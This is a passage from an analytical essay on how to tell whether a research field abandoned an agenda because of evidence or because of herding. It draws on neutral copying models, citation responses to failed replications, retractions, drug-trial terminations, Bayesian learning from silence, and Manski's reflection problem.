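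But Griliches had also found very strong acceleration in the early phases of adoption, which Young's smooth learning model does not allow. Young's explanation is that farmers saw results only once a year, at the end of the season, so the evidence arrived in bunches. This is plausible, and research results presented at annual conferences arrive in bunches too. But the explanation weakens the test, because a slow start was the only feature that learning required and thresholds did not. So the corn data are fairly good evidence against contagion and much weaker evidence against thresholds. Young writes that his analysis "is not an identification strategy" and is no substitute for data on individuals, though it can help to rank explanations when only totals exist.

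### A baseline of pure copying

In *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary* (2008), the anthropologist R. Alexander Bentley worked out how much a field's vocabulary would change if nobody had a reason for their choice of words, then looked for changes that were too large or too orderly to explain that way.

Bentley borrowed this baseline from population genetics, where it is called the neutral model. Each year a new set of N keywords replaces the old one. A fraction μ of them are new inventions, and each of the rest is a copy of a keyword picked at random from the previous year. No keyword is better than any other, so one that makes up 5% of the total has a 5% chance of being the source of any given copy.

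Two predictions follow that an observer can check. If a keyword has share v, the variance of its share from one year to the next is

V = v(1 − v)/N

and if one ranks keywords by popularity, the fraction of the top list that changes each year is about √μ. When 1% of keywords are new, about one word in a top ten should change every year, and when 4% are new, about two should. The model also predicts a long-tailed distribution, with a few very common keywords and many rare ones, but Bentley concedes that many other processes produce that.

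The square-root rule is an approximation. *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models* (Evans and Giometto, 2011) examined it in two models of copying and innovation. *Role of Neutral Evolution in Word Turnover During Centuries of English Word Popularity* (Ruck, Bentley and colleagues, 2017) quotes the formula from those simulations, in which turnover in a list of the top y words is 1.4 × μ^0.55 × y^0.86 × n^0.13, where n is the number of words per period. The exponent on μ is close to one half, as Bentley assumed. But turnover also rises with size, so a literature ten times as large should have about 35% more of it. This matters because Bentley had proposed that a link between size and turnover would indicate selection, his term for choosing a word because of something about the word itself.

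He compared four literatures, each made up of all the papers citing one influential work. The two social science works were Bourdieu's 1977 book on social practice and Nahapiet and Ghoshal's 1998 paper on social capital. The two physics works were Witten and Sander's 1981 model of how particles clump together and Barabási and Albert's 1999 model of networks with a few highly connected hubs. The keywords come from the papers' titles and the authors' keyword lists. The figures below are averages for 2002 to 2006. The last column is the observed variance of the five most common keywords divided by the approximate variance that copying alone would produce.

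| Literature | Keywords a year | Share that were new | Turnover in the top five | Observed variance ÷ variance from copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bourdieu | 1,671 | 26% | continued | 1.25 |
| Nahapiet and Ghoshal | 885 | 25% | continued | 2.26 |
| Witten and Sander | 1,050 | 18% | levelled off | 1.36 |
| Barabási and Albert | 2,660 | 19% | almost stopped | 2.33 |

In both physics literatures, turnover in the top five keywords had almost stopped by the last several years, while in both social science literatures it continued at a high and steady rate. Bentley concluded that the social science vocabularies fitted random copying and that selection was at work in the physics ones. A shortage of new words can't explain why only the physics lists settled, because the share of new keywords fell over the period in all four literatures, from 48% to 13% in the network papers and from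 52% to 14% in the social capital papers. Size can't fully explain the contrast either, since the clumping list settled even though that literature was smaller than the Bourdieu one.

The variance test, however, divides the literatures by age rather than by discipline. Word use in the two newer literatures varied more than copying predicts, while in the two older ones it stayed close to the prediction. Each word's ratio is based on only four yearly changes, so chance alone would push it above 2.6 no more than about one time in twenty. Five of the twenty words exceed 2.6, and three of those are in the social capital literature, which is supposed to show drift. Bentley points out that the social capital words rose and fell without any direction, whereas "complex", with a ratio of 5.85, doubled its share of the network papers' vocabulary in four years. That distinction is reasonable, but it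 comes from looking at the curves, not from the copying baseline.

"Consistent with random copying" also means less than it seems to, because he checked only whether turnover continued, not whether it was as fast as the model predicts. With a fifth to a quarter of keywords new each year, the square-root rule predicts that two or more of the top five will change annually. His chart of cumulative turnover, which counts only first appearances, shows far less change than that, even in the social sciences. The rule may not apply here, though, since the simulations behind it kept μ below 5%.

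### How far a topic can drift by itself

For a single topic, the variance formula is easy to use. Suppose a forum carries 200 posts a year and 40 of them, or 20%, are about one research agenda. If everyone picks a topic by copying a random post from the year before, the standard deviation of next year's share is

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. A fall from 20% to 17% is therefore unremarkable, and nobody should look for a reason behind it. A fall to 9% in one year is 11 points, or nearly four standard deviations, and copying noise would produce one that large less than once in 10,000 tries.

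The answer depends heavily on how the observer sets up the calculation. Variance accumulates over time, so if the same fall took four years, the relevant standard deviation is about 5.6 points and the fall is slightly less than two standard deviations. A drop of that size is unsurprising if the observer picked this agenda out of thirty because it had fallen.

Posts are also not independent choices. If 50 people each wrote four of the 200 posts, all four on the same topic, N is really 50. The standard deviation is then 5.7 points even for a single year, and the fall is again less than two standard deviations. Bentley's data have a similar problem, because he counts each keyword as a separate choice although authors choose a paper's keywords together.

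Finally, the formula leaves out the effect of new topics. If a fifth of next year's posts are on new topics, every old topic loses a fifth of its share on average. The expected share is then 16%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and 9% is 2.7 standard deviations below it. If there are also only 50 independent authors, the fall is less than 1.5 standard deviations. The same fall can therefore be anything from near-certain proof that something happened to no proof at all, and we can't tell from the counts alone which version of the calculation is right.

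Topics also usually decline. *TELS* (2022), a study of keywords in the social science papers of the journal *PNAS* from 1990 to 2021, found that most keywords were short-lived and only a few had a lasting effect on the field. Over those years, the keywords clearly shifted from anthropology and evolution towards neuroscience and social problems, but this shift doesn't imply that anyone had refuted the anthropology.

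### Ruling out drift does not rule out herding

If the calculation holds up and a topic has fallen by four standard deviations, random copying looks very unlikely. But random copying is the mildest form of copying. In Bentley's model, people copy topics in proportion to their popularity, and everyone has equal influence. If many people leave a topic because one prominent researcher left, or because they prefer whatever the majority is doing, its share can fall much faster than random copying allows. Ruling out random copying therefore leaves the likelihood ratio between updating and herding close to 1.

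A settled vocabulary is just as ambiguous. Bentley reads the frozen lists in physics as selection, and physicists may have found the words that best described their subject. But if people favor popular words out of proportion to their popularity, a word that gets ahead stays ahead, and the top of the list should freeze for that reason alone. Shared tools can also keep a vocabulary fixed. Once everyone's software, datasets and search terms use one name for a thing, the name is hard to change even if it is poor.

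Selection also covers much more than evidence. Bentley acknowledges that his method can detect selection but can't show what kind it is. A funder's call for proposals or a prestigious journal's preferences would count as selection, and neither shows that a topic is promising. One of Bentley's own examples shows how little a departure from drift can mean. In the network literature, the word "networks" declined steadily while "network" rose, at about twice the variance that copying predicts. Researchers had switched from the plural to the singular, presumably without learning anything about networks.

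### Rival models that fit the same curve

A related weakness of Young's tests is that the three models don't cover every possible explanation. *Innovation Diffusion in Time and Space* (Kandler and Steele, 2009) compares social influence with an explanation in which nobody influences anybody. Everyone wants the product from the beginning, but incomes differ, and the price starts high and falls. Each person buys as soon as they can afford it. The result is an S-shaped curve like that of a fashion.

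They tried this on black-and-white television sets in the United States, which went on sale in 1946. They assumed that a household would spend up to about a tenth of its annual income on a first set, took the spread of incomes from independent estimates, and let the price fall by about 12% a year relative to incomes. The resulting curve had roughly the right shape and timing, even though the model included no imitation. Adding some social influence improved the fit by delaying purchases among richer households.

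Marketing researchers had earlier explained the same sales with the contagion model. Imitation was 9 times as strong as independent adoption in one estimate and about 25 times as strong in another. Kandler and Steele note that neither estimate was constrained by independent evidence of how much people imitated.

Kandler and Steele also return to hybrid corn, which spread outwards from eastern Iowa, as one would expect if farmers were learning from their neighbours. But Griliches preferred to explain the pattern by the seed companies' decision to target regions with large farms and a lot of corn first. Hybrid seed also cost farmers almost ten times as much as seed they grew themselves, so farms with poor yields had good reason to wait. The spread of tractors through Illinois likewise matched differences in farm size and crops between counties. Kandler and Steele conclude that one usually cannot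 tell from curves, or even maps, which factor dominated.

Young accepts that when something outside the group drives adoption, such as a falling price, the adoption curve can take almost any rising shape, depending on how the price falls and how people's price limits vary. The same can happen in research. If a method needs computing power that gets cheaper every year, groups with larger budgets will adopt the method first, and the curve could look like learning or like fashion even if none of the groups reads the others' papers.

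### Abandoning a topic in a growing field

Both methods suit cases where a stable population adopts something new, but when a research agenda declines, people are usually leaving it while the wider field grows.

Young assumes that people who adopt something do not later abandon it. His models can still describe researchers leaving an agenda if we treat departure as the thing they adopt, so that p is the share of the agenda's original researchers who have left. But the test for learning then changes, because evidence about a new method comes from its adopters, who are few at first, while evidence about an old agenda comes from the people still working on it, who at first are nearly everyone. In Young's notation, the initial acceleration under learning changes from −λ²F(0), which is always negative, to λ[f(0) − λF(0)], where F(0) is the share of people ready to leave without any new evidence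 and f(0) measures how many the very first evidence would persuade. If f(0) is large enough, departures accelerate from the start, and an observer who applied the original test to them would wrongly rule out learning.

A more basic problem is that an agenda's share can fall just because the field grows. Suppose the forum with 200 posts has 445 the next year, of which 40 are still about the agenda. The agenda's share has fallen from 20% to 9%, though the same people may be writing the same number of posts about it. The drift test does not help, because a larger N makes the expected noise smaller. The standard deviation is now 1.9 points, so the fall is 5.8 standard deviations. The test correctly rules out copying noise as the cause, but an observer could easily mistake this for strong evidence that researchers had turned against the agenda, when its share fell only because there were more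 posts about other topics.

Growth can also slow turnover in a list of the most popular items. Ruck and colleagues studied three centuries of English books and found that turnover among the 500 and the 1,000 most common words fell by about 1.2% a year from 1700 to 2000. They reproduced much of the pattern with a model in which a rapidly growing number of writers copy from a small, slowly changing canon, and no word is better than any other. Newcomers to a research field resemble those writers if they all start with the same reading list. If a growing field's most popular topics stop changing, its members may have settled on good topics or may just have read the same few things.

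An observer can avoid the effects of growth by following a fixed group of people instead of a share of posts. But the group may be too small for Young's tests, which assume a large population. If twenty people worked on the agenda at its peak, the curve of their departures has at most twenty steps, and two people who leave in the same month because they shared an office could determine whether the curve seems to accelerate.

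## Whether work stops after negative results are published

Observers can rarely tell from the shape of a decline in work on an agenda why researchers left, but they can compare its timing with a dated event. If researchers leave because another group published a negative result in March, they should leave after March. Researchers on similar agendas that nobody has refuted should mostly stay, and the people who relied most on the refuted claim should react most strongly.

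If a field is updating on evidence, attention to an agenda should fall after a negative result with a known date. It should fall more than attention to matched agendas without such a result, and it should fall most among researchers whose work depended on the refuted claim.

Suppose an agenda produced 40 papers in the two years before a failed test and 20 in the two years after it. Unrefuted agendas of the same size and age fell from 40 papers to 32 over the same years. The first agenda would probably have fallen to about 32 anyway, so the failed test is needed to explain only 12 of the 20 lost papers. Suppose also that 20 of the original 40 papers took the refuted claim as a premise and the other 20 only shared its topic. If the premise papers fell to 5 and the topic papers to 15, when both would otherwise have fallen to 16, then 11 of the 12 extra papers lost were premise papers. A researcher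 who leaves because others are leaving has no particular reason to check whether her own work used the claim, so a difference this large would favour updating over herding.

### Failed replications in psychology

Psychology is a good field for testing this because large teams have repeated many of its well-known experiments, and each attempt has a publication date. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) tracked citations of four effects that had failed to replicate in large studies at many laboratories. The replications were registered in advance and had samples 23 to 211 times as large as the originals. The best known of the four effects is ego depletion, the claim that exerting self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. The original 1998 study had 67 participants and reported an effect of about two standard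 deviations. In 2016, 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

Researchers cited the 1998 study about as often after the replication as before it, 191 times in 2015 and 199 times in 2019. The share of citing articles that used it to support ego depletion also barely changed, from about 79% to 77%. The change was clearer for facial feedback, the claim that people's facial expressions affect what they feel. Citations to its original study fell from 56 to 41 a year, while citations to other articles from the same journal and year kept rising. The share of citing articles that were favourable fell from 88% to 78%.

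Some of the citing authors were unconvinced by the replications, and others may not have known about them. In 2019, only 18% of the articles that cited the 1998 study also cited its replication. Across all the cases, 60 articles cited a replication and still cited the original favourably, and 31 of them gave an argument in its defence, usually that the replication had used a different method. This argument has some merit for ego depletion, because the replication used a computer task from a 2014 study instead of the 1998 procedure. More than 88% of the articles that cited the 2014 study also cited the replication. This fits the part of the diagnostic about dependence, because their authors were closest to the procedure that had failed, but the 2014 study had only 36 citations.

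Larger samples also show a weak response. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) examined 98 articles from 2008 whose replication results appeared in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) found little evidence that citations adjusted after 95 replications from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) also covered papers from economics and general-interest journals. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than the rest, the gap did not change once the failure was public, and only 12% of later citations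 acknowledged the failure.

These studies use many of the same replications, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) used a larger sample of 228 failed replications and did find a decline, which averaged 14% over a 14-year period and grew with time. Connor explained in Times Higher Education's *Papers that fail to replicate ‘less likely to be cited’* that yearly citations fell gradually compared with those of papers that had not failed. The two sets of results are compatible, since 98 articles are probably too few to distinguish a 9% fall from no fall. In a post for The Good Science Project, von Hippel wrote that researchers still cited the failed findings as much as the successful ones, which is a stronger claim than his own estimate supports.

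Even so, few readers can have changed their behaviour. If citations fell by 9% and 3% of the remaining articles mentioned the replication, then fewer than 12% of the people who would have cited the original visibly responded.

Citations also respond slowly. In 2012 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman publicly warned that John Bargh's studies of social priming, which claimed that subtle cues change how people behave, might not replicate. *Psychological Science is Self-Correcting* (2019), a post on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, found that citations to Bargh kept rising after the warning. They peaked in 2014 and have since fallen to 49% of the peak, according to the blog's *Citation Counts in Psychological Science After the Bubble Burst* (2024). The blog presents this as a case of science correcting itself without any retraction. That may be right, but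 the count covers one researcher with no matched comparison, and an observer in 2014 would have concluded that the doubts had no effect.

### What a weak response implies

Researchers who keep citing a failed finding may just be carrying on as before, neither updating nor herding. A field that does this will have fewer evidence-driven shifts, so an observer should start with lower odds that any particular shift was evidence-driven.

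Because researchers usually respond weakly to a failed replication, a strong response is also harder to explain. If a paper's citations typically fall by 14% after a failed replication, and a research agenda loses half its researchers within a year of one, the failure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The evidence may have been unusually convincing, or it may have convinced a few researchers whom others then followed.

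Citations are a poor measure of whether researchers have abandoned a topic. Citing a famous study in an introduction takes little effort, and someone who gave up ego-depletion experiments in 2016 may still mention the 1998 paper in 2019. The citation studies show that failed findings stay in the literature, but don't measure how many people still work on them.

### Retractions and the research around them

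A retraction is harder to miss than a failed replication, because the journal withdraws the paper. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied how 1,104 retractions in the life sciences affected neighbouring research. For each retracted paper, they found articles on similar topics by other authors, published before the retraction. They measured similarity with PubMed's algorithm, which relies heavily on keywords that professional indexers assign, so authors could not disguise a connection by changing their terms. They compared each related article with the articles printed immediately before and after it in the same journal issue.

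The retracted papers lost 69% of their citations relative to similar controls. The related articles lost 5.7% on average, and the loss depended on what the retraction implied about the findings.

| What the retraction implied | Retractions | Change in citations to related articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The findings still stood (for example, a publisher had printed the article twice) | 202 | No significant change |
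| The findings were in doubt (for example, others could not replicate them) | 289 | −8.7% |
| The findings were invalid (fraud or a fatal mistake) | 589 | −6.2% |

The first row is a useful control because a retraction over a duplicate printing is public and embarrassing but carries no information about the science. The neighbouring articles lost nothing. When the findings were invalid, related articles that had cited the retracted paper, and so had probably built on it, lost 14.8%. Older articles that the retracted paper had cited gained about 6%, perhaps because the researchers who stayed in the field relied on them more.

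The retractions also led to fewer new papers in these fields than in control fields, and to an even sharper fall in funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Neither the number of papers nor the funding recovered during the study.

This pattern fits every part of the diagnostic, but updating may not fully explain it. Among the retractions for invalid findings, only those involving deliberate deception hurt the neighbouring articles, which lost nearly 8%. Honest mistakes had no effect on them on average, although a fatal mistake invalidates a finding as completely as fraud does. Authors at companies, who presumably care less about academic standing, also reacted much less than academics did. Part of the response may therefore come from scientists avoiding a tainted field to protect their reputations. In a 2012 working paper of the same title, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that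 the evidence fits this explanation, but that they could not rule out learning.

The comparison between fraud and honest mistakes is weaker than it seems. Almost 60% of the retractions for invalid findings came in groups, for instance because one investigator had faked several papers. If fraud tends to lead to more retractions than mistakes do, neighbouring researchers have more to learn from it. The effects on individual careers are similarly ambiguous. In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) found that citations to a scientist's earlier, unretracted articles drop by 10% after a retraction. Clancy adds in *Does Science Self-Correct?*, a review of this research, that less prestigious scientists suffer more. This could be snobbery, but readers also have less other evidence about an obscure scientist's reliability, so they should learn more from a single retraction.

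After a retraction, related articles lost 14.4% of their citations in popular fields, compared with 3.4% in other fields. A field counted as popular if an unusually large share of its papers had appeared in the few years before the retraction. Azoulay and colleagues connect this difference to competition among scientists. It would also fit the fragility of cascades, if many people had joined the popular fields by copying others.

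The diagnostic also can't show whether a response was the right size. In 2005, Woo-Suk Hwang and colleagues claimed in *Science* to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and the journal withdrew the paper within a year after evidence of fraud. Researchers then avoided everything in it. They took several years to start exploring some of the methods it had proposed, and in late 2007 a Harvard group showed that some of its lesser claims were useful. By contrast, researchers were right to leave the physicist Jan-Hendrik Schön's line of work on organic materials. He had faked his results, and later work suggested that the effect he reported is impossible in those materials. In both cases, an observer would have seen work fall sharply after a refutation with a known date.

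### Drug developers and their rivals' failures

In drug development, outsiders can see directly when a company stops a project. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, each pairing one drug with one disease. All had reached phase II trials, typically the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. He measured how much more often companies stopped a project in the two quarters after a rival stopped a related one. Two projects share a technology if both drugs act on the same biological target in the same way.

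| The rival's failed project | Change in the rate at which companies stopped their own |
| --- | --- |
| Same technology, same disease | +109% |
| Same technology, different disease | +17% |
| Different technology, same disease | No significant change |

When Krieger counted all three kinds of failure together, the effect disappeared. Failures of a different technology for the same disease were by far the most common, and a company learns little from them about whether its own drug will work. They also remove a competitor, which is a reason to continue, and companies with few competitors were indeed less likely to stop after one. Similarly, an observer who lumps together every failure related to a research agenda could miss real updating, so only failures of an assumption that the agenda shares should count.

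A company's own evidence also matters. Phase II failures elsewhere did not affect projects in phase III, which already had more data of their own. Similarly, a research group with years of good results from a method may have sound reasons to keep using it after another group's early trial fails.

Incyte announced in spring 2018 that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism and gave epacodastat's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own drug of this type, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition, and cited the emerging data on the mechanism.

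Even the 109% increase is modest in absolute terms. Companies stopped about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so doubling the rate gives about 2.5%. Within two quarters of a closely related failure, companies would have stopped only about 5% of the exposed projects. Companies stopped 2,550 projects, and Krieger estimates that they would have stopped about 129 fewer, or 5%, if they could not learn from rivals. Most decisions to stop must have had other causes, such as a company's own disappointing data.

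The drug data also don't separate updating from herding completely. The events in Krieger's study are rivals' decisions to stop, and the first announcement often contains few details. Companies reacted about equally whether or not the rival had issued a press release, so some may have inferred bad news from the decision itself, as people do in the cascade model. The difference between technologies doesn't rule this out, because that inference would also apply mainly to drugs that share the technology. It does count against a cruder form of herding, in which companies leave a disease just because others are leaving it.

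Some companies that stayed may also have been herding. After a failure in a different disease, companies with few remaining rivals on the same technology were about 85% more likely than usual to stop, while those with many reacted much less. Krieger suggests that companies with many rivals may have been waiting for the others' results, which is sensible, or may have taken their rivals' persistence as confirmation that the technology was sound.

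### When silence is evidence

Researchers who abandon a field without a published negative result are not necessarily herding, because they can also learn from an absence of results. *Research Waves* (Baccara, Levy and Razin, 2024) models how researchers choose between two fields when they are unsure whether either is sound. In one version of the model, a sound field eventually produces a conclusive breakthrough, and an unsound one produces nothing.

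Let p be the probability that an agenda is sound, and λ the yearly rate at which a sound agenda would produce a breakthrough. Over a very short time dt, a sound agenda stays silent with probability 1 − λdt, and an unsound one always does. After a silent interval, Bayes' rule gives

new p = p(1 − λdt) ÷ (1 − pλdt)

and as the interval shrinks, this becomes

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p)

Going t years without a breakthrough multiplies the odds that the agenda is sound by e^(−λt). If λ is 0.5 a year, a sound agenda would take two years on average to produce a breakthrough. Starting from 50%, p would then fall to 38% after one year without a breakthrough, 27% after two and 18% after three. Researchers could therefore reasonably lose most of their confidence even if nobody had published a failure and they had copied nobody.

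They could also lose it at different times. Suppose each person stops once p falls below 25%. Someone who started at 50% stops after 2.2 years, someone at 70% after 3.9 years, and someone at 80% after 5.0 years. To an outsider, the optimists would seem to be following the sceptics out.

However, the rule for stopping is an addition to the model, because researchers in the model can never leave a field once they have joined it. The model supports the claim that silence should lower people's confidence, but it only makes predictions about people who have not yet chosen, so it can't predict when researchers will quit.

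Suppose that A looks more promising than B at first, and that researchers are impatient enough for many of them to join A immediately. The longer they publish nothing, the less promising A looks, while the estimate for B barely changes because hardly anyone is working on it. If A started at 50%, B stayed at about 40% and λ were 0.5 for A, A would fall behind after about ten months. Some time later, if enough people are still undecided, a second group joins B. B's share of the combined field then rises, although nobody has left A or published a negative result about it. This is a composition effect, but the lack of results from A is evidence that supports the shift.

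The rate λ also depends on how many people are working. If adding researchers doubled λ to 1 a year, three silent years would take p from 50% to 5%. If nearly everyone leaves, λ falls towards zero and p stays close to its value when they left. Years of silence from an abandoned agenda are therefore almost no evidence against it.

In some fields, silence is evidence that an agenda is sound. If an unsound agenda would produce a clear failure at rate λ and a sound one never would, the sign in the equation changes, and three silent years raise p from 50% to 82%. Krieger makes this point about clinical trials, where failures are hard to hide, so no news about a rival may be encouraging. Baccara and colleagues find that in this version everyone joins A unless bad news arrives early, because confidence in A grows as more people work on it without a failure. If researchers leave an agenda during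 such a silence, they must have a reason other than the silence, and herding becomes a more likely explanation.

Real agendas can produce both kinds of news. If a sound agenda yields breakthroughs at rate g and an unsound one yields clear failures at rate b, then during a silence

dp/dt = (b − g)p(1 − p)

so silence lowers p only if breakthroughs would come faster than failures. An observer can't read these rates off a silent record, but researchers sometimes state their expectations when they begin. If they wrote that they hoped for a working method in about two years, three silent years are a serious disappointment. If they expected it to take ten, λ is about 0.1, and the same silence only takes p from 50% to 43%.

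Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of herding cases and 30% of updating cases lack a published negative result. The likelihood ratio for updating over herding is then 0.43, so the absence of such a result is moderate evidence of herding. In fields where researchers can learn from a lack of published results, the figure for updating might be 60%. That would raise the ratio to 0.86, making the absence very weak evidence of herding.

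Leaving because of silence can be reasonable and still turn out to be a mistake. Baccara and colleagues give the example of mRNA drugs and vaccines, an idea from the late 1980s. Hundreds of scientists worked on it for decades while their colleagues increasingly regarded it as too unreliable, until it succeeded during the Covid-19 pandemic. They also mention Geoffrey Hinton, who persisted with neural networks long after most of his discipline had given up on them. Neither success shows that those who lost confidence earlier were herding, since an agenda with an 18% chance of being sound should turn out to be sound about one time in five or six.

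### Which came first

Many negative results stay private. Replication Index blames the poor record of social priming partly on researchers who hid studies that did not show the predicted effect. A group whose experiments fail in January may leave a research agenda in March and publish the failure in December, if at all. Judging by publication dates, the group would then seem to have left before there was any evidence.

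Checking for this requires knowing when people ran the experiments. Registered plans, code repositories and early drafts often carry dates. If private failures caused the departures, groups should leave soon after their own experiments end, and groups that ran the relevant tests should leave before groups that did not. Rumours make the timing harder to interpret. Krieger notes that if rivals hear of a disappointing trial before the official announcement, some will react early, and the measured response to the announcement will be too small.

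A research agenda's decline can also cause negative results to be published. While the agenda is popular, a researcher with a failed experiment may expect hostile reviewers and not publish it. Once enthusiasm fades, researchers have less to lose and publish their old failures. Azoulay and colleagues considered a related possibility, that scientists resort to misconduct after they discover that their field is running out of ideas.

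The timing check compares the agenda with its matched controls before the negative result appears. If the agenda was already declining by 15% a year relative to the controls, and continues to decline at the same rate afterwards, the result does not explain the decline. Azoulay and colleagues found no difference between related and control articles in the years leading up to a retraction. Krieger found no significant change in the three quarters before a rival stopped. These checks are evidence against reverse causation in both studies, but they require frequent records. With one count a year, an observer would miss a decline that began six months before the result.

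It also helps to know when the failed test began. If a team registered its plan while the agenda was still growing, fading enthusiasm can't explain why they ran the test, though it may explain why they felt free to publish it.

Ordinary decline after a peak is harder to rule out because people tend to test prominent claims, which are often near the height of their popularity. Attention would then fall after the test even if the claim had passed. Von Hippel's comparison of failed and successful replications helps because both groups contain claims that someone thought worth testing. A similar comparison could be made between a research agenda that failed a public test and others that passed similar tests at the same age. If attention fell as much for the agendas that passed, the failure probably didn't cause the decline.

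Without a suitable comparison, the observer can repeat the calculation with a false date for the negative result. If a date two years earlier produces an equally large fall, the true date has no special importance. This check would not rule out a wider change that coincided with the result. Hardwicke and colleagues acknowledge that the modest decline in favourable citations may partly reflect growing concern about weak methods across psychology.

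The recorded date of abandonment can also be wrong. Some drug projects stay officially open for years after anyone last worked on them, and a company might use a rival's failure as an excuse to close one. Krieger therefore repeated the analysis, also counting projects with no further reported activity as stopped, and got similar results. Similarly, the date of a research group's last experiment is a better guide to when it stopped working on a topic than the date it announced it had moved on.

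Finally, the observer has to decide how long to wait. Companies reacted to the closest failures within about six months, while the effect of failed replications on citations grew over many years. An observer who stops counting early will miss slow updating, but the longer she waits, the more new grants, tools and fashions will also affect the count. She can stop sooner if she counts newly started projects instead of papers or citations, because a researcher can decide not to begin an experiment the day after reading about a failure, whereas papers already under review may keep appearing for another year or two.

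## Whether groups move independently or follow leaders

If eight groups drop an agenda within a few months of each other, they may not have made eight separate judgments against it. Seven may have followed the first, or all eight may have lost the same funder. Comparing the dates of the departures with the date of a negative result rules out some explanations, but it doesn't show how the groups affected one another.

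### Why simultaneous movement proves little

The same difficulty arises wherever members of a group behave alike. Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), which became a journal article in 1993, examines when data on what people did can show that they influenced each other. For example, a teenager may drop out of high school because many of her schoolmates do, or because the make-up of the school, such as how well off its families are, affects her directly. Manski calls this the reflection problem because a group's average behaviour reflects what its members do, so the two move together whether or not the average influences anybody.

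Suppose everyone in a research community sees the same evidence against an agenda. A simple version of Manski's model gives the probability that a member leaves this year as

γ × (strength of the evidence) + β × (share of the community that leaves)

where γ measures how strongly people respond to evidence and β how strongly they copy. The share that leaves is the average of these probabilities, so it appears on both sides of the equation. Solving for it gives

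share that leaves = γ × (strength of the evidence) ÷ (1 − β)

Suppose the evidence has strength 1 and 30% of the community leaves. This could happen if people copy nobody (γ = 0.3, β = 0) or if they copy heavily (γ = 0.03, β = 0.9). More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases, because all communities with the same value of γ ÷ (1 − β) behave identically.

Manski shows that copying is easier to detect if people in the same group have different evidence and the groups also differ on average. Suppose a failed experiment raises a researcher's probability of leaving by 20 percentage points (γ = 0.2), and copying raises it by half the share of her community that leaves (β = 0.5). In one community 20% of experiments failed, and in another 60% did. A researcher with a failed experiment then leaves with probability 24% in the first community and 32% in the second. If nobody copied,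 the probability would be 20% in both. An observer can therefore look for copying by comparing researchers who had the same results in different communities.

This comparison assumes that a researcher notices only her colleagues' departures. If she also reads about their failed experiments, she will leave more often in the second community through evidence-driven updating, without copying anyone. So the comparison can show that colleagues influence her, but not whether she is responding to their evidence or their choices. The observer also has to know whom each researcher pays attention to, which could be her office mates or famous people she has never met, and Manski proves that data on behaviour alone can't reveal this.

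### Friends who would have left anyway

Data on who knows whom may not be enough to show whether researchers influence each other. If a researcher leaves an agenda soon after her friends do, they may have influenced her, but *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two other reasons why friends act alike. One is homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. In the paper's example, two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because both were recently injured, and the injuries also change their weight. An observer who didn't know about the injuries might conclude that one friend's weight had affected the other's. The second reason is that friends often share surroundings, which can affect them both.

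Shared values and shared circumstances are both common in research communities, and either can make one person's departure from a method predict another's even if the two never discuss work. Two people may become friends because they care a lot about careful measurement, and each may later drop a method because its results are hard to measure. Two others may have met at a company that has just cut its interpretability budget, and both may stop working on interpretability as a result.

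Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that similarity, influence and the direct effects of people's traits generally can't be told apart without strong assumptions. They also showed that asymmetries between people with one-way ties don't identify causes. A student's moves may track her adviser's more closely than the reverse because she follows the adviser's work closely and the adviser pays little attention to hers. But the same pattern could appear if the adviser heard about disappointing results six months before the student and both acted on them as soon as they heard.

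Imitation can also be mistaken for independent judgment. Shalizi and Thomas found that in very simple models of imitation, people's choices can correlate with their lasting traits, even when the traits give them no reason to prefer one choice. Suppose philosophers and engineers in a field each talk mostly to their own group, and one influential engineer happens to abandon a research agenda. If other engineers copy her, leaving will correlate with an engineering background. An observer might then conclude that engineers saw a technical flaw that philosophers missed.

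### What separates a shock, independent learning and following

Three kinds of detail can still make one explanation more likely than another: the order in which groups move, whether their moves depend on personal ties, and what happens when a leader leaves for reasons unrelated to the agenda.

| What to look at | Common shock | Independent learning | Following a leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
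| Order of moves | Close together, with the most exposed groups first | Spread out, with the groups that ran relevant tests first | Leader first, then others once they have had time to notice |
| Personal ties | Unconnected groups move too | Moves depend on whether a group's work used the failed claim | Moves depend on ties to the leader, even where her evidence doesn't apply |
| A leader leaves for unrelated reasons | No change | Little change | Work by people around the leader changes |

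The order in which groups move is the easiest sign to misread, because a leader often has the best data and would tend to move first even if everyone else learned independently. Very close timing is more informative. If groups need at least two months to notice that another has stopped working on an agenda, and eight stop in the same week, they probably weren't reacting to one another's departures, though they could have discussed their plans beforehand. Comparing several shifts also helps. If the first group to leave is usually the one that ran the decisive experiment, groups are probably learning from the evidence. If the same group always leaves first, even on agendas it never tested, the others are probably following it.

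An observer can test whether ties matter by comparing people who have only the tie with people who have only the evidence. Suppose a prominent researcher gives up a method after a failed test, and that in a normal year 10% of people leave any given method. If 30% of the researchers who use her method but don't know her leave it in the following year, while only 10% of her former students who use a different method leave theirs, the evidence seems to matter more than the relationship. If the figures are reversed, her students are probably following her. Former students who use the same method don't help much with this test, because they may leave either because she did or because she showed them unpublished data.

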